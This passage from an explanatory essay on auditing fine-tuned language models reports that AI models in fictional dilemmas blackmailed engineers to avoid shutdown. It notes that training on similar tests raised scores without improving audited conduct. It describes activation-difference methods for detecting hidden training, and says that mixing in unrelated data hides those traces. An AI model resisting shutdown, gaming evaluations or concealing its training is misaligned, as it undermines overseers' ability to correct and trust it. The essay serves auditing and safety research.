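Developers can also make a test less informative by training on cases that resemble it. In 2025 Anthropic described fictional dilemmas in which AI models from several companies sometimes behaved badly, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried different ways of training this behaviour out of older Claude models. Training on similar dilemmas improved the models' scores on the original ones, but the models did no better in separate audits of their conduct.

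Training a model to advise people who face ethical dilemmas worked better. It reduced the model's own misbehaviour on the fictional dilemmas to about zero, although advising someone is very different from facing a dilemma oneself. Documents about the principles Claude should follow and stories about AI systems that behave well also helped.

A reviewer should keep some tests away from whoever trains the model. The same applies to the hospital's stored orders, but because those rules are written down, a reviewer can also read an adjustment and see whether it is a general rule or an exception for one patient. With a fine-tuned model, a reviewer can find out how far the improvement extends only by running different tests.

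Developers can't verify a model's learned rules by reading the fine-tuning data alone, because the data's effect depends on what the model learned earlier. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of their values before fine-tuning them. Two models that then went through identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents described. Similarly, the two ontologies discussed earlier diverged over co-amoxiclav after the same edit, but an engineer can find the axiom responsible in an ontology. In a language model, the earlier influence is spread through the weights, so the developer has to test every fine-tuned model, even if the same data worked well on its predecessor.

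### Comparing activations before and after training

Researchers can also compare what happens inside the two models. As a language model processes text, each layer represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Subtracting the old model's activation from the new model's for the same text shows what training changed at that layer and position in the text. The resulting list of numbers is hard for a person to interpret.

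Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used a simple method that they call the activation difference lens:

1. Both models read 10,000 texts that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning.
2. A program averages the difference between their activations at each of the first five positions.
3. It translates each average into the words most closely associated with it.
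4. It also adds the average, multiplied by some factor, to the new model's activations while the model answers ordinary questions, which exaggerates the effect of the training.

One model had been fine-tuned only on sequences of numbers that made it prefer cats. The method produced words such as "cat" and "kitty". When the program exaggerated the difference, a request for a joke about a barista led to an answer about "cozy cat coffee".

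To measure how much this reveals, Minder and colleagues gave the results to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked what each of 33 fine-tuned models had learned. Some models had learned false facts, some had learned a secret word, and others had learned from Turner's bad advice. The agent could also ask each model and its original version five questions. It identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of the models and gave a largely complete description for 30%. An agent that could only chat with the models identified the broad aim for 39%, even with 50 questions, and gave a largely complete description for 1%.

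The traces seem to come from overfitting. All the examples in a narrow training set share a subject, so the model can do better on them by always representing that subject, even when the input is unrelated. To test this explanation, the researchers removed the traces from three models. All three then did worse on the fine-tuning data, and two did better on ordinary text.

Anyone who wants to hide the training can therefore mix in unrelated text. Adding one unrelated sample for every ten fine-tuning samples greatly weakened the traces. With equal amounts of both, the agent's grades no longer showed that it reliably understood the training. Some models learned the false facts less well from the mixed data, but often only slightly. Broad training, such as teaching a model to chat, also left few or no readable traces. Most of the success was therefore with narrow, unmixed training in small research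 models, an easier case than an ordinary commercial update.

More recent methods describe activations in whole sentences. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested a pair of models trained together. The first turns an activation into a short text, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone, so the text has to carry as much of the information as possible. They applied the first model to the differences in activations between three of Turner's misaligned models and the original model all three came from. They compared this method with the activation difference lens and an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations. An AI agent then guessed what each misaligned model had learned, and another model graded the guess from 1 to 5.

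| Fine-tuning data | Difference lens | Activation oracle | Text from activations | Chat only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

The agent in the last column could ask the models five questions, while the others had only the activation results. All three methods did better than chat, but a grade of 2 requires only that the agent name the subject or notice that the advice is bad. No method reached 3 on the medical model. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that the generated texts tended to open with a description of style and format and mentioned the subject of the training only in passing. The agent's conclusion rarely included the bad behaviour. A reviewer might thus learn that someone had trained the model on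 medical advice but not that the advice was dangerous.

The method also has trouble with larger changes to the model. A pair trained on the original model still worked on lightly fine-tuned versions of it, but not on a version with extensive further training on code. After such a change, an owner would have to train a new pair, which takes a lot of computing power.

Another approach breaks activations down into recurring features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas, and looks for features that only the fine-tuned model has. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of these methods, notes that a new feature may come from the text used in the comparison rather than from the fine-tuning. One remedy is to learn the features in stages, first from the original model running on the fine-tuning data, then from the fine-tuned model running on the original data, and finally from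 the fine-tuned model running on the fine-tuning data. Features that appear only in the last stage probably come from the fine-tuning.

Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions, that someone who trains a network can plant certain changes that no efficient test will find, so better tools won't remove this limit. For the rules that matter most, the hospital can rely less on such tests by keeping the five lines outside any language model that suggests prescriptions, as AWS does with its agent policies. The model would still need testing, but fine-tuning it could not change what the lines block, and reviewers could check the blocking rule with all the methods that work on written rules.
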